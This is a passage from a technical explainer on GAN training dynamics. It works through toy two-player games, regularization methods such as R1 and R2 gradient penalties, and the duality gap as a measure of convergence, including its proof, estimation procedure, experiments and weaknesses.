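(ψ(T) − ψ(0)) / T.

On a circle of radius r this is at most 2r/T in size, and the same argument bounds the average of ψ. The average of the pair therefore tends to the equilibrium at the origin as T grows, although the pair itself stays at distance r.

In game B, where L = −θ² + 4θψ − 2ψ², the field is v = (2θ − 4ψ, 4θ − 4ψ) and the Jacobian has rows (2, −4) and (4, −4). The eigenvalues are −1 ± i√7, so training spirals inward. One full turn takes about 2.4 units of time and leaves (θ, ψ) at 9% of its earlier distance from the origin. Simultaneous updates converge only if the step size h is below 0.25. With h = 0.3, (θ, ψ) spirals outward.

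So training on B settles at the origin, which is the Stackelberg solution but not a Nash equilibrium. The 2 in the Jacobian means that the generator would move away from 0 if the discriminator stayed fixed. But the discriminator moves toward ψ = θ, where the generator's slope has the opposite sign and pushes the generator back toward 0.

This only works if the discriminator learns fast enough relative to the generator. If the generator's learning rate is r times the discriminator's, the first row of the Jacobian becomes (2r, −4r) and the eigenvalues add up to 2r − 4. When r exceeds 2, this sum is positive and training moves away from the origin. Neither definition of equilibrium refers to learning rates, so whether a GAN settles depends on the training method as well as the game.

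### Which methods converge locally

Mescheder and colleagues worked out which common methods are locally convergent, meaning that training returns to the equilibrium if it starts close enough and the learning rate is small enough. The answer depends on whether the data fill their space or lie on a thin surface within it. Photographs probably lie on such a surface, since almost every random grid of pixels looks like noise.

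| Method | Data fill the space | General case |
|---|---|---|
| No regularization | yes | no |
| Wasserstein GAN, WGAN-GP | no | no |
| DRAGAN (pulls the discriminator's slope near real data toward 1) | yes | no |
| Instance noise (added to real and generated samples) | yes | yes |
| Consensus optimization (penalizes the gradient norm of both players) | yes | yes |
| Zero-centered gradient penalties | yes | yes |

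A "no" means that a counterexample exists, not that every run fails. The entries for the Wasserstein methods assume a fixed number of critic updates per generator step, which is how people usually train them.

Thin surfaces make convergence difficult because the discriminator can have a slope at right angles to the surface. Suppose the generator already matches the data. No sample lies off the surface, so the loss does not flatten the slope in that direction. The generator then follows the slope and leaves the surface. In game A, the "surface" is the single point 0, and ψ is the slope.

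A zero-centered gradient penalty removes the slope directly. Mescheder and colleagues proposed two simple versions. R1 adds

(γ/2) · E‖∇D(x)‖²

to the discriminator's loss, averaged over real data, and R2 does the same over generated samples. In game A both reduce to (γ/2)ψ², which puts −γ in the lower right corner of the Jacobian. The eigenvalues become

−γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − 1).

With γ = 1 the eigenvalues are −0.5 ± 0.87i, so training spirals into the solution instead of circling it. With γ = 2 both are −1 and there is no rotation. Raising γ to 10 slows convergence, because the eigenvalues become −9.9 and −0.1 and the one nearer zero limits the speed. WGAN-GP pulls the discriminator's slope toward 1 instead of 0, so the discriminator still pushes even when the generator has reached the data.

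Mescheder and colleagues proved that, for general networks, training with R1 or R2 converges locally, with the distance to the solution shrinking by at least a constant factor per step. They assume that some allowed generator reproduces the data distribution exactly (the realizable setting). They also assume that the discriminator can be flat around the data and is strong enough to detect any small deviation of the generator.

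Their experiments support the theory only in part. On CIFAR-10, training was stable with R1 and R2 and unstable without regularization. WGAN-GP also did well, which surprised them. They suggest that it may circle the equilibrium so closely that image quality doesn't suffer, or that it may reach an "energy solution", where the discriminator's scores form a bowl with the data at the bottom and the generator moves down towards the data. They saw energy solutions on points arranged in a circle, both with WGAN-GP and with no regularization.

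Those tests on points in the plane covered four datasets and six network designs. The researchers had to judge convergence by the quality of the samples, which they measured by an estimated Wasserstein distance to the data. They chose small problems because, for larger ones, "we lack a metric that can reliably detect non-convergent behavior".

### The 2025 extension and the limits of local proofs

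Huang and colleagues carried the proof over to R3GAN, the GAN they introduced in 2025. Its loss scores each generated sample relative to a real one:

f(D(G(z)) − D(x)), with f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)),

averaged over noise and real data. On a dataset with a single point, this loss differs from the classic one only by a constant. The gradient field is the same, so unregularized training circles just as before. With R1 or R2 all the relevant eigenvalues have negative real parts. The assumptions barely change, except that the discriminator may now take any constant value on the data, since only differences between scores matter.

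R3GAN has a better FID than StyleGAN2-ADA on CIFAR-10, 1.96 against 2.42. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in many categories, it reaches 2.09 at 64 × 64 pixels with one pass through its network, while the diffusion model EDM reaches 2.23 with 79 passes. R3GAN's recall on CIFAR-10, a measure of how much of the real variety the samples cover, is 0.57.

Most of the gain came from the architecture rather than the loss with the convergence proof. In a step-by-step comparison on faces, Huang and colleagues first removed StyleGAN2's special features, which gave an FID of 12.46. The new loss lowered it to 11.65, and a modern architecture lowered it to 7.05. They argue that stable training made it possible to change the architecture freely. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it, since the stripped-down version with the older loss also trained stably.

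An experiment in the same paper shows the limits of a local proof. On StackedMNIST, which has 1,000 modes, the new loss with R1 alone diverged early in training, even though the proof covers this combination. Changing γ from 0.1 to 100 didn't help. The discriminator's gradient on generated samples exploded because R1 controls the gradient only on real data. That is enough near the equilibrium, where real and generated samples coincide, but early in training they are far apart. Adding R2 fixed the problem, but no theorem covers a start from random parameters.

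Shortcuts can also break the guarantee without much warning. Applying the penalties only once every eight batches, a trick from StyleGAN2, made FID slightly worse on real images but caused complete failure on StackedMNIST and several toy datasets. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) adopts the R3GAN loss but approximates the penalties, while the proof is for the exact penalty. It estimates the discriminator's slope by comparing its scores before and after adding a little noise to the input.

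Local proofs also don't establish how close to the equilibrium training has to start or how small the learning rate has to be. Real generators probably can't reproduce the distribution of photographs exactly, in which case the equilibrium the proofs describe doesn't exist.

### Measuring rotation in trained GANs

The theory predicts rotation, but before 2019 the evidence came mostly from toy games. Berard and colleagues looked for it in trained networks. They used two losses, the non-saturating loss and WGAN-GP, and three datasets:

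- 10,000 points from a mixture of two Gaussians on a line, with one hidden layer of 100 units in each network
- MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a standard convolutional GAN
- CIFAR-10, with a deeper residual network.

For each, they drew a straight line through parameter space from the random starting point to the best-performing parameters found in training, and extended it slightly beyond them. They computed two quantities along this line.

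The path-norm is the length of the joint gradient, and it shows whether the end point is near a stationary point. It has to include both players' gradients, because one can be almost zero while the other is not.

The path-angle is the cosine of the angle between the gradient field and the line. Under pure attraction, the field points toward the end point from both sides, so the cosine changes sign there. Under pure rotation, the field is at right angles to the line, so the cosine is near zero except for a bump close to the end, which appears because the saved parameters are never exactly at the stationary point.

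They also computed the eigenvalues with the largest absolute values for the Jacobian and for each player's Hessian (the matrix of its own second derivatives). The Hessians show whether the end point could be a local Nash equilibrium, where the generator's loss can't curve downward in any direction while the discriminator stays fixed.

The gradient norm was small at the end points, and the path-angle showed a bump in every case. The eigenvalues had large imaginary parts, so rotation also occurs beyond toy games. They clustered near the imaginary axis, where attraction is weak, with the non-saturating loss, and spread further toward the stable side with WGAN-GP. Berard and colleagues think this spread might explain WGAN-GP's slightly better performance. Most end points appeared to be stable.

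In all of these cases, the generator was at a saddle point of its own loss, not a minimum. It could still have lowered its loss by moving in certain directions if the discriminator had stayed fixed. On CIFAR-10 with the non-saturating loss, the discriminator was at a saddle point too. These GANs performed well, so a good generator doesn't require a local Nash equilibrium. Game B is a small example of the same structure. Berard and colleagues compare it to a ball on a saddle that rotates fast enough to keep the ball from rolling off. Farzan Farnia and Asuman Ozdaglar proved in 2020 that some GAN problems have no Nash equilibrium.

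Conversely, when the game isn't zero-sum, as with the non-saturating loss, training can move away from a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the generator minimizes ½θ² + 2θψ over θ and the discriminator minimizes ½ψ² + 2θψ over ψ. The origin is a Nash equilibrium because neither can lower its loss by changing only its own parameter. But the eigenvalues there are −3 and 1, and the positive eigenvalue means that training moves away from the origin.

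The evidence for saddle points is stronger than the evidence for stability. One clearly negative eigenvalue in the generator's Hessian rules out a local Nash equilibrium. Stability requires every eigenvalue of the Jacobian to have the right sign. Computing only the largest few can't establish that, because a smaller one may be unstable.

The researchers picked parameters that performed well and then tested whether they were stable, so their results don't show how many stable points perform badly. Their main image results come from ExtraAdam, a version of the Adam optimizer that takes a trial step first and then uses the gradient found there. Plain Adam sometimes ended at unstable points. In game A with h = 0.1, the trial step helps by turning growth of 0.5% per step into shrinkage of about 0.5%.

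The path-angle by itself can mislead. In game B at θ = 0.1 and ψ = 0, the field is (0.2, 0.4), which points partly away from the origin. The path-angle measured along the θ axis would therefore suggest that the origin repels training, although training from that point ends at the origin.

### Noise, cost and averaged weights

In practice one computes gradients on small batches, and a batch gradient isn't zero even where the true gradient is zero. The measured norm therefore levels off at a floor set by sampling noise. Averaging over four times as many examples halves the floor. The parameters also keep moving around the stationary point, which is why Berard and colleagues used several nearby end points and plotted the median.

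The gradient norm also has no natural scale for what counts as "small". Multiplying L in game A by 0.001 makes the norm a thousand times smaller, but the pair still circles, only more slowly. And a tiny gradient can mean failure, as it does for the generator early in training under the original GAN loss.

Eigenvalues don't depend on the starting point, but they take a lot of computation to find. The two CIFAR-10 networks of Huang and colleagues have about 42 million parameters together, so their Jacobian has about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ entries and would need about 7 petabytes of storage. Berard and colleagues avoid storing the matrix by computing only its products with vectors, each of which takes one extra round of differentiation. A standard solver finds the largest eigenvalues from many such products. This is feasible at a few checkpoints but not throughout training.

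*Limited-Memory LRSGA* (2025) reports a lower-compute stability check alongside FID. It estimates the Jacobian in a reduced number of dimensions and calls training stable if the largest absolute eigenvalue of the update is below 1. The margin can be so thin that a small estimation error would be enough to confuse a game that converges with one that doesn't. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the largest absolute eigenvalue is 0.9999 for game B, which converges, and 1.000000005 for game A, which doesn't.

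Averaging the generator's weights causes a different problem. Many GANs keep a second copy of the generator, updated after each step by

θ_avg ← β·θ_avg + (1 − β)·θ,

with β just below 1, and use only this copy to make samples. Huang and colleagues do this too. On CIFAR-10 the influence of old weights halves every 5 million training images, or roughly every 10,000 steps. In game A such a copy also circles the origin, but with a memory of 10 units of time its circle is about a tenth as wide. That may be why GANs that never settle can still give good samples.

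But the discriminator trained against the generator's current weights, not the averaged ones, so the training run's gradient norm and eigenvalues describe a generator that nobody will use. Pairing the averaged generator with the latest discriminator doesn't help much, because the two never trained together. Averaging weights also differs from mixing outputs. In game B, the mixed equilibrium uses the generators 1 and −1, and averaging them gives 0, which is neither of them.

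*Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) adds a training penalty that pulls the generator toward its own averaged copy. This makes the averaged copy a third variable in the one-parameter game. For any positive penalty, all eigenvalues of the game's Jacobian have negative real parts, so the circling stops. In this design, a stability check at least includes the averaged copy.

### Settled failures and unsettled successes

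A GAN can settle on a bad generator. *Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments* (2026) analyzes a simplified GAN that has to find hidden directions in noisy data. One of its stationary points is total failure, where the generator has learned none of them. If the generator learns more slowly than the discriminator, this point is stable whenever

λ_max < τη²,

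where λ_max is the strength of the strongest signal, η the noise level and τ the discriminator's learning rate. Under the same condition, full recovery of the directions is stable as well. An eigenvalue check would pass both.

The best-known case of the reverse is BigGAN, a large image generator trained on ImageNet and described in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2019). The quality of its samples improved for a long time, then collapsed within a few hundred steps. To find a warning sign, Brock and colleagues tracked many statistics and found the largest singular values of the weight matrices most informative. The largest singular value of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. In some layers of the generator, this value grew throughout training and exploded at the collapse.

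This detected the collapse but didn't predict it, since the collapse didn't happen at a consistent threshold. Limiting the growth in the generator didn't prevent it, so they let training collapse and reported scores from checkpoints saved just before.

In BigGAN, an R1 penalty with γ = 10 prevented collapse but cut the Inception Score by 45%. This score rewards images that a classifier labels with confidence and that cover many labels. Even the weakest penalty that prevented collapse lowered the score by 20%, so the run that later collapsed produced the better generator. Huang and colleagues use R1 and R2 and get an FID of 2.09 on ImageNet at 64 × 64, against 4.06 for a deeper version of BigGAN. This suggests that the drop in quality depended on the architecture and loss function of the time.

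## The duality gap: definition, proof and first experiments

The gradient norm and the eigenvalues depend only on the objective near the current parameters, so they can miss a much better move farther away. The duality gap accounts for such moves because each player's best reply can lie anywhere in its allowed range.

### Definition

For a generator θ and a discriminator ψ, the duality gap is

DG(θ, ψ) = max L(θ, ψ′) − min L(θ′, ψ),

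with the maximum over all discriminators ψ′ and the minimum over all generators θ′. The first term is the value of the game against the worst discriminator for this generator. The second is its value against the worst generator for this discriminator. Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating GANs via Duality*, an early version of their paper on the measure, describe the gap as a difference between two orders of play. In the first term the generator commits and the discriminator replies, and in the second the discriminator commits first.

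The gap is never negative. To see this, add and subtract the current value L(θ, ψ):

DG = [max L(θ, ψ′) − L(θ, ψ)] + [L(θ, ψ) − min L(θ′, ψ)].

The first bracket is what the discriminator could gain by changing alone, and the second is what the generator could gain. Neither can be negative, because a player can always keep its current parameters. The sum is therefore zero only when neither player can gain by changing alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

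The same argument works if the players randomize. Suppose the generator's parameters come from a distribution P and the discriminator's from a distribution Q. Then

DG(P, Q) = max E[L(θ, ψ′)] − min E[L(θ′, ψ)],

where the first average is over θ from P and the second over ψ from Q. The two opponents don't need to randomize, since a mixture of replies can't do better on average than the best reply in it. This version is zero exactly at a mixed Nash equilibrium. In game B, for example, the mixed equilibrium has the generator at 1 or −1 with equal probability and the discriminator at 0. The first term is the largest value of −1 − 2ψ′², which is −1, and the second is the smallest value of −θ′², which is also −1, so the gap is zero. No single pair in game B has a gap of zero, though.

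### The gap in game A

In game A, L = θψ and both parameters lie between −1 and 1. The value against the worst discriminator is |θ|, as in the first section. The worst generator for ψ sits at 1 or −1 with the opposite sign to ψ, which gives −|ψ|. So

DG = |θ| + |ψ|,

and it is zero only at the origin, the one Nash equilibrium.

With very small steps, training circles the origin. On a circle of radius 0.5, the gap stays between 0.5 and 0.71, so unlike the loss, it never gives the false impression that training has converged. With larger simultaneous steps, training spirals outward and the gap grows.

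The gap is much less informative about the generator. When θ is 0 and ψ is 0.5, the generator matches the data perfectly and the gap is 0.5. A quarter of a turn later, the generator is at its farthest from the data, and the gap is again 0.5. Over a full turn, the correlation between the gap and the generator's distance from the data, |θ|, is only 0.20. The gap measures the generator and discriminator together, and on average over the turn, half of it comes from the discriminator, which a user would discard.

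The size of the gap also depends on the allowed ranges. If both ranges in game A were twice as wide, every gap would double. With no limits, the gap would be infinite everywhere except at the origin. *Frequency-Based Hyperparameter Selection in Games* (2026) notes this problem for games with unlimited parameters and restricts the search to bounded sets large enough to contain the solution. Network weights have no such natural bounds, so in practice the length of the search sets the limit.

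The gap is a single number that is smallest at the equilibrium, so one can also train a GAN by minimizing it directly. Grnarova, Kilcher and colleagues (2021) did this in *Generative Minimization Networks* to avoid the competition between the players. In game A, moving down the slope of |θ| + |ψ| shrinks both parameters at once, without circling. A GAN trained this way would need another measure as an independent check.

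### Proof that the gap is at least the JSD

Grnarova and colleagues proved that, in the classic GAN game with objective M, a small gap also means a good generator if both networks have unlimited capacity. Unlimited capacity means that the generator can produce any distribution q and the discriminator can output any value D(x) at each point x.

Start with the first term. The derivation in the first section gave the value against the best possible discriminator:

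max M(q, D′) = JSD(p, q) − log 2.

For the second term, the minimum over all generators can't be higher than the value for any particular generator. Choose the one that reproduces the data, so that q′ = p. Then

min M(q′, D) ≤ M(p, D) = ½ · E[log(D(x)(1 − D(x)))],

with the average over real data. The product D(1 − D) is largest at D = ½, where it equals ¼. The right-hand side is therefore at most ½ log ¼, which is −log 2.

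Subtracting a number that is at most −log 2 adds at least log 2, so

DG ≥ JSD(p, q) − log 2 + log 2 = JSD(p, q).

The second part of the theorem is that the gap is zero if q = p and D is ½ everywhere. The first term is then −log 2. The second is also −log 2, because a discriminator that always outputs ½ gives the same value against every generator.

A gap of zero guarantees that the generator is perfect, but a perfect generator still has a positive gap when it is paired with the wrong discriminator. Suppose the data are half cats and half dogs, the generator reproduces them exactly, and the discriminator outputs ¾ on cats and ¼ on dogs. A generator that made only cats would do better against this discriminator, so the gap is 0.42.

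The gap can vary widely for a single generator, such as the one that makes flawless cats and no dogs. If the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere, the gap is 0.216, which is exactly the JSD. If the discriminator has instead learned to output ⅓ on cats and 0.99 on dogs, a rival generator that makes only dogs would lower the second term to −2.58, and the gap becomes 2.10. As the discriminator's output on dogs approaches 1, the gap grows without limit, even though the generator being measured stays the same. A large gap can therefore occur with a mediocre generator or even a perfect one.

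The assumption of unlimited capacity matters too. In game A, let the generator pick θ = 0.5 or θ = −0.5 with equal probability, and let ψ be 0. The gap of this mixture is zero, although every sample is 0.5 away from the data, because a straight line through the origin can detect only the average position of the samples, which matches the data.

### The minimax loss

Grnarova and colleagues call the first term of the gap the minimax loss. It is useful on its own and measures only the generator. In game A it is |θ|, which falls to zero whenever the generator matches the data. In the classic game it is JSD − log 2, and in a Wasserstein GAN it is the Wasserstein distance. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (Sidheekh, Aimen and Krishnan, 2021) extends this to f-GANs, which use a broad family of other divergences.

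Computing the minimax loss requires only samples from the generator, so it can also be used for diffusion models or any other generator. But it can't test for equilibrium, because it doesn't depend on the current discriminator. Its best value also depends on the objective. It is −log 2 in the classic game and 0 in the Wasserstein one, while the target for the duality gap is always 0.

### How to estimate the gap

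For real networks neither term has a formula. Computing the exact gap is NP-hard, as Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in general. Grnarova and colleagues instead train the two opponents for a limited time:

1. Split the data into three sets with no examples in common, and train the GAN on the first.
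2. At a checkpoint, copy both networks. Using the second set, train the copied discriminator against the frozen generator for a fixed number of steps. Train the copied generator against the frozen discriminator in the same way.
3. On the third set, compute M for the generator with its new opponent and for the discriminator with its new opponent. The difference is the estimated gap.

The third set is included because an opposing discriminator could memorize the second set and then look stronger on those examples than it is.

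Starting the opponents from the current networks saves time, since they don't have to be trained from scratch. It also helps to keep the estimate from going negative, because each search starts at the current value of M and, if the optimizer works properly, moves it in the opponent's favor. The estimate is still too low whenever a search stops before finding the best reply.

Grnarova and colleagues also tried a version that took even less computation. Instead of searching for the strongest opponents, they picked them from ten saved checkpoints. This worked better when the set included checkpoints from later in training as well as earlier ones, but the later ones don't exist yet when someone is monitoring a run in progress.

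Mode collapse in the opposing generator during the search doesn't matter, because this generator only has to find the discriminator's weakest point, and a single kind of sample is enough for that. Grnarova and colleagues checked this on a GAN that had reached equilibrium. The opposing generator collapsed, and the gap was still 0.002.

### Clusters of points and handwritten digits

The first experiments used points in the plane, where one can count exactly how many clusters the generator covers. The points came from 8 clusters on a ring, 20 on a spiral or 25 on a grid. For each dataset, Grnarova and colleagues trained a stable GAN and an unstable one. They made training unstable by cutting the generator's learning rate to a tenth and, on the ring, also doubling the discriminator's. In the table, a "good" sample lies within three standard deviations of a cluster's center.

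| Run | Duality gap | Clusters covered | Good samples out of 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, stable | 0.04 | 8 of 8 | 2,375 |
| Spiral, stable | 0.14 | 20 of 20 | 1,999 |
| Grid, stable | 0.03 | 25 of 25 | 2,370 |
| Ring, unstable | 13 | 2 of 8 | 152 |
| Spiral, unstable | 1.22 | 1 of 20 | 1,724 |
| Grid, unstable | 12.09 | 3 of 25 | 37 |

The gap easily separates the successes from the failures, but it doesn't rank the failures by coverage. The unstable spiral covers the smallest share of its clusters but has by far the smallest gap of the three.

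A value of 13 must partly reflect the discriminator. M is an average of log probabilities, so the first term of the gap can't be above 0, and the second must be −13 or lower. As with the cats and dogs, the discriminator has become very confident in a way that a rival generator could exploit.

Within stable runs, the minimax loss followed the number of covered clusters more closely than the gap did. Averaged over ten runs, its correlation with that number was −0.97 on the ring, −0.93 on the spiral and −0.95 on the grid. The gap's correlations were −0.63, −0.59 and −0.71.

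These unstable GANs kept switching between clusters. To test a collapse that settles, the researchers trained a GAN on MNIST until it produced only one class of digit and stayed there. They gave the opponents 400 steps. The gap's curve was flat but above zero, so it revealed a problem that checks for whether training has settled would miss. The gap isn't fully dependable, however, because Sidheekh and colleagues later found collapsed GANs whose estimated gap was close to zero.

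Another experiment shows how the gap could help someone decide when to stop training. The data were seven clusters arranged in a circle on a plane in three-dimensional space. Earlier work found that a GAN without regularization collapsed on this dataset in every run after 50,000 steps. Grnarova and colleagues saw the unregularized GAN's gap fall to a small value, stay there until about 40,000 steps, and then rise. They concluded that training should stop between 20,000 and 40,000 steps. With regularization, the gap quickly fell close to zero and stayed there, apart from occasional spikes. These spikes coincided with worse samples, so they seem to reflect real disturbances rather than measurement noise.

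### Cosmology, sound and text

Because the duality gap requires no labeled photographs, it is most useful for other kinds of data. Grnarova and colleagues tested it on a WGAN-GP that generates maps of how matter is distributed in slices of simulated universes. Cosmologists judge such maps by three statistics: a histogram of mass, a count of peaks, and the power spectrum, which describes how much the density varies at each scale. The researchers computed how far each statistic was from its value on real simulations and correlated that error with each measure during training.

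| Measure | Mass histogram | Peak count | Power spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duality gap | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Minimax loss | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| FID | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.34 |

Both measures beat FID on every statistic, which makes sense for data so unlike photographs. The correlations are still moderate. With a correlation of 0.38, a straight-line fit to the gap accounts for about 14% of the variation in the peak error, so the gap is a poor substitute for counting the peaks. The minimax loss again does better than the gap, probably because the cosmological statistics, like the minimax loss, depend only on the samples.

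For sound, the GAN generated time-frequency representations, which show how strong each frequency is at each moment. Not every such representation corresponds to a possible sound, and an existing consistency score measures how close a representation comes to doing so. The duality gap and the minimax loss both followed this score during training, the minimax loss more clearly. The evidence is a plot of one run, with no correlation coefficients.

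For text, the researchers used SeqGAN, a GAN that generates sentences. They compared the duality gap and the minimax loss with two likelihood scores, one for generated text under a reference model and one for real text under the generator. All four measures gave the same best time to stop training. Here too the evidence is a single set of curves, but a practitioner would want the measure to identify a good stopping point.

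### Testing the minimax loss on real photographs

Grnarova and colleagues tested which flaws the minimax loss detects by using real CIFAR-10 photographs in place of generated ones. They left out some classes, added classes missing from the "real" set, or repeated a few images many times. They also added noise, blurred the images or twisted them. The minimax loss and FID responded to all of these changes, but the Inception Score did not detect the added classes or the repeated images.

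In a related test, the minimax loss was −1.69, −2.53 and −3.14 with two, four and six classes in the generated set. The order is right, because lower is better and more classes are better. But a discriminator that outputs ½ everywhere scores −0.69, or −1.39 if one leaves out the factors of ½ in M, and the worst discriminator can't score lower than that. Unless the reported losses use yet another scale, the trained discriminators did worse than guessing on the test images. One can't convert these losses into a JSD.

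### Four GANs on CIFAR-10

For the final comparison, the researchers trained four GANs on CIFAR-10 for 200,000 steps each. The first used the non-saturating loss with no regularization. The second added spectral normalization, which limits how steep the discriminator can be by dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value. The third added a gradient penalty as well, and the fourth was a WGAN-GP. They trained the opponents for 150 steps. The last two columns give the correlation of each measure with FID during training.

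| GAN | FID | Gap | Minimax loss | Gap and FID | Minimax loss and FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating | 28.65 | 2.36 | −1.07 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| With spectral normalization | 22.25 | 0.21 | −1.31 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| With both | 23.46 | 0.23 | −1.30 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| WGAN-GP | 72.23 | 4.53 | −0.20 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

FID, the gap, the minimax loss and the Inception Score all rank the four GANs in the same order. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a random ordering of four GANs would match FID's one time in 24. The two best GANs are nearly tied, with gaps of 0.21 and 0.23 estimated on only 400 test images. In effect, the ranking distinguishes two similar good GANs, a worse one and a much worse one.

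Computing the gap took 27 seconds, compared with 121 seconds for FID and 7 for the minimax loss. Checking the gap every 1,000 steps would add about an hour and a half to a run of this length.

The correlation of 0.32 is the most worrying result in the table, because a monitor would be most valuable for the GAN without regularization, which is the most likely to go wrong. Grnarova and colleagues suggest that its discriminator may get worse while its generator improves. Game A shows how this can happen, and has a low correlation for the same reason. If so, the gap measures the pair correctly but won't help a user who wants to keep the best generator. The minimax loss still had a correlation of 0.88.

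The final scores fit this explanation. Subtracting the gap from the minimax loss gives the second term, which is −3.43 for the GAN without regularization and −1.52 for the one with spectral normalization. Their gaps differ by 2.15, of which 1.91 comes from the second term and 0.24 from the first. Spectral normalization probably lowers the gap partly by preventing the discriminator from becoming very confident, whether or not it improves the samples.

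A later test by another group was less favorable to the gap. Sidheekh and colleagues trained a Wasserstein GAN with weight clipping on three datasets and found that the gap's correlation with FID was 0.845 on MNIST, 0.213 on CIFAR-10 and 0.263 on faces. They attribute the low correlations to missing Nash equilibria and propose a modified gap as a remedy, so they had an interest in showing the original's weakness. Still, the correlations for CIFAR-10 and faces are even lower than 0.32.

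### One game for GANs that trained on others

Grnarova and colleagues computed the gap for all four GANs on the classic game with objective M, although none of them trained on exactly that game. They used one objective because gaps from different objectives aren't comparable. They argue that a better discriminator should be harder for the worst generator to fool, regardless of how the discriminator was trained.

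This is reasonable for the non-saturating loss. Its discriminator already trains on M. Its generator has a different loss, but for a fixed discriminator both generator losses are lowest when all samples fall where D is highest. With an unlimited generator, the gap is therefore zero for the same pairs in both games.

Using M is harder to defend for a Wasserstein GAN. Adding 5 to every score leaves the critic's objective unchanged, but computing M requires turning the scores into probabilities. With the logistic function, a generated sample with a score of 0 has D = 0.5 before the change and D = 0.993 after it, and log(1 − D) falls from −0.69 to −5.01. The second term of the gap can thus shift by several units because of a constant that has no meaning for the Wasserstein GAN. The gap of 4.53 may partly reflect this. The minimax loss avoids most of the problem because it replaces the critic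 with a newly trained discriminator, and it also ranks the WGAN-GP last.

### The reviewers' objections

NeurIPS 2019 published the paper by Grnarova and colleagues along with its reviews. One reviewer asked why a measure from game theory should be a good test for images in particular. The reviewer thought that a good measure has to model the distance between images, which depends heavily on the type of data, and rated the paper's significance "good, but not great". The authors replied that each objective corresponds to a divergence, whatever the data are. They added that their measure had agreed with specialized scores in every field they had tried and did not require labels. The reviewer accepted the point about labels but kept the rating. The summary decision called the work novel and useful and drew the authors' attention to the same doubt about images.

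The theory seems to support this doubt. Real and generated photographs probably overlap very little, which puts the JSD close to log 2 however good the images are. With an unlimited discriminator, almost every image generator would therefore get the same minimax loss as one that fails completely. The values on CIFAR-10 differ because the opposing discriminator is an ordinary network trained for 150 steps. Nothing in the theorem implies that such a network's mistakes should follow image quality, so the case for using the measure on images has to rest on its agreement with FID.

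Another reviewer objected that the theorem gives only a lower bound on the gap and asked for an upper bound. The authors replied that the minimax loss equals the JSD minus a constant, so it gives the distance directly. This answers the objection for the minimax loss with an ideal discriminator, but the gap itself has no upper bound in terms of the JSD, as the cats and dogs example shows.

The same reviewer called the approximation of the gap "rather ad hoc" and asked how close it comes to the true value. The authors replied that training for a fixed number of steps is common practice, and they added an experiment on data from a one-dimensional Gaussian, where they could find the worst generator by searching a fine grid and train the worst discriminator until it stopped improving. The fixed-step estimate had a correlation of 0.81 with this more exact one. This supports the method in one dimension,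 but a grid search is not feasible over the millions of parameters in an image generator.

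## Estimating the duality gap, and how the estimate goes wrong

The exact duality gap requires two global optimizations, but in practice each search runs for only a few hundred gradient steps from the current weights. If the search is weak, the estimate can therefore be near zero for a bad GAN as well as a good one.

### How search errors weaken the guarantee

Let ψ_w be the discriminator and θ_w the generator that the two searches find, and suppose that each search gets within ε of its optimum:

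M(θ, ψ_w) ≥ max M(θ, ψ′) − ε

M(θ_w, ψ) ≤ min M(θ′, ψ) + ε.

The estimate is M(θ, ψ_w) − M(θ_w, ψ), so it is at least the true gap minus 2ε. With networks of unlimited capacity the true gap is at least the JSD, which gives the bound that Grnarova and colleagues state:

estimate ≥ JSD − 2ε.

The JSD can be as large as the estimate plus 2ε. The generator that makes flawless cats and no dogs has a JSD of 0.216, so if each search falls 0.108 short of its optimum, the bound allows an estimate of zero. The JSD never exceeds 0.693, so once ε reaches 0.347, the bound allows an estimate of zero even for a generator that fails completely. Nobody knows ε for a real GAN, because calculating it would require the optimum that the search is trying to find.

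### Stuck at the origin of game B

Game B, where L = −θ² + 4θψ − 2ψ², shows how a search can fail. Training on B settles at the origin. There the discriminator can't improve on 0, but the generator could move to 1 or −1 and lower the objective to −1, so the true gap is 1. (Whether this point should count as converged anyway is the subject of the next section.)

At the origin both slopes are zero. A gradient search that starts there never moves, and the estimated gap is 0.

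Each search now starts 0.01 away from the origin and uses a step size of 0.1. With ψ fixed at 0, the generator's slope is −2θ, so each step multiplies θ by 1.2. The discriminator's search moves back toward 0 and adds almost nothing to the estimate.

| Search steps | Generator found | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | −0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.062 | 0.004 |
| 20 | 0.383 | 0.15 |
| 26 | 1 (edge of the range) | 1 |

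A small push fixes the problem, but only if the search is long enough. With 10 steps, the estimate would still look like convergence.

Real training also never stops exactly on a stationary point. If it left θ at 0.000001 and ψ at 0, a search without any added push would reach the edge after 76 steps, and noise from small batches would probably reduce that number. In practice, the plain estimate may therefore be weak more because the search starts too slowly for the number of steps it is given than because it can't move at all.

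### The perturbed duality gap

Sidheekh and colleagues used this idea to build a new estimator, the perturbed duality gap. It follows the same procedure as the plain estimate, but before the search it adds random noise, drawn uniformly between −σ and σ, to every weight of the copied networks. The original networks don't change, so the method still evaluates the current pair.

The argument for adding noise comes from work on how gradient descent escapes saddle points in ordinary minimization. The starting points near a saddle point from which gradient descent fails to escape form a "stuck region". This region fills very little of the ball from which the noise is drawn, so a random start almost always lands outside it. At a local Nash equilibrium, no nearby reply is better, so the search should return to the point it was at before the noise was added.

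In game B, the stuck region depends on how long the search runs. Twenty steps multiply θ by 38, so a start within 0.013 of zero ends below 0.5 and gives an estimate below 0.25. If σ is 0.1, this happens 13% of the time, and every four extra steps roughly halve that chance. A single perturbed estimate is therefore random, so it makes sense to average several.

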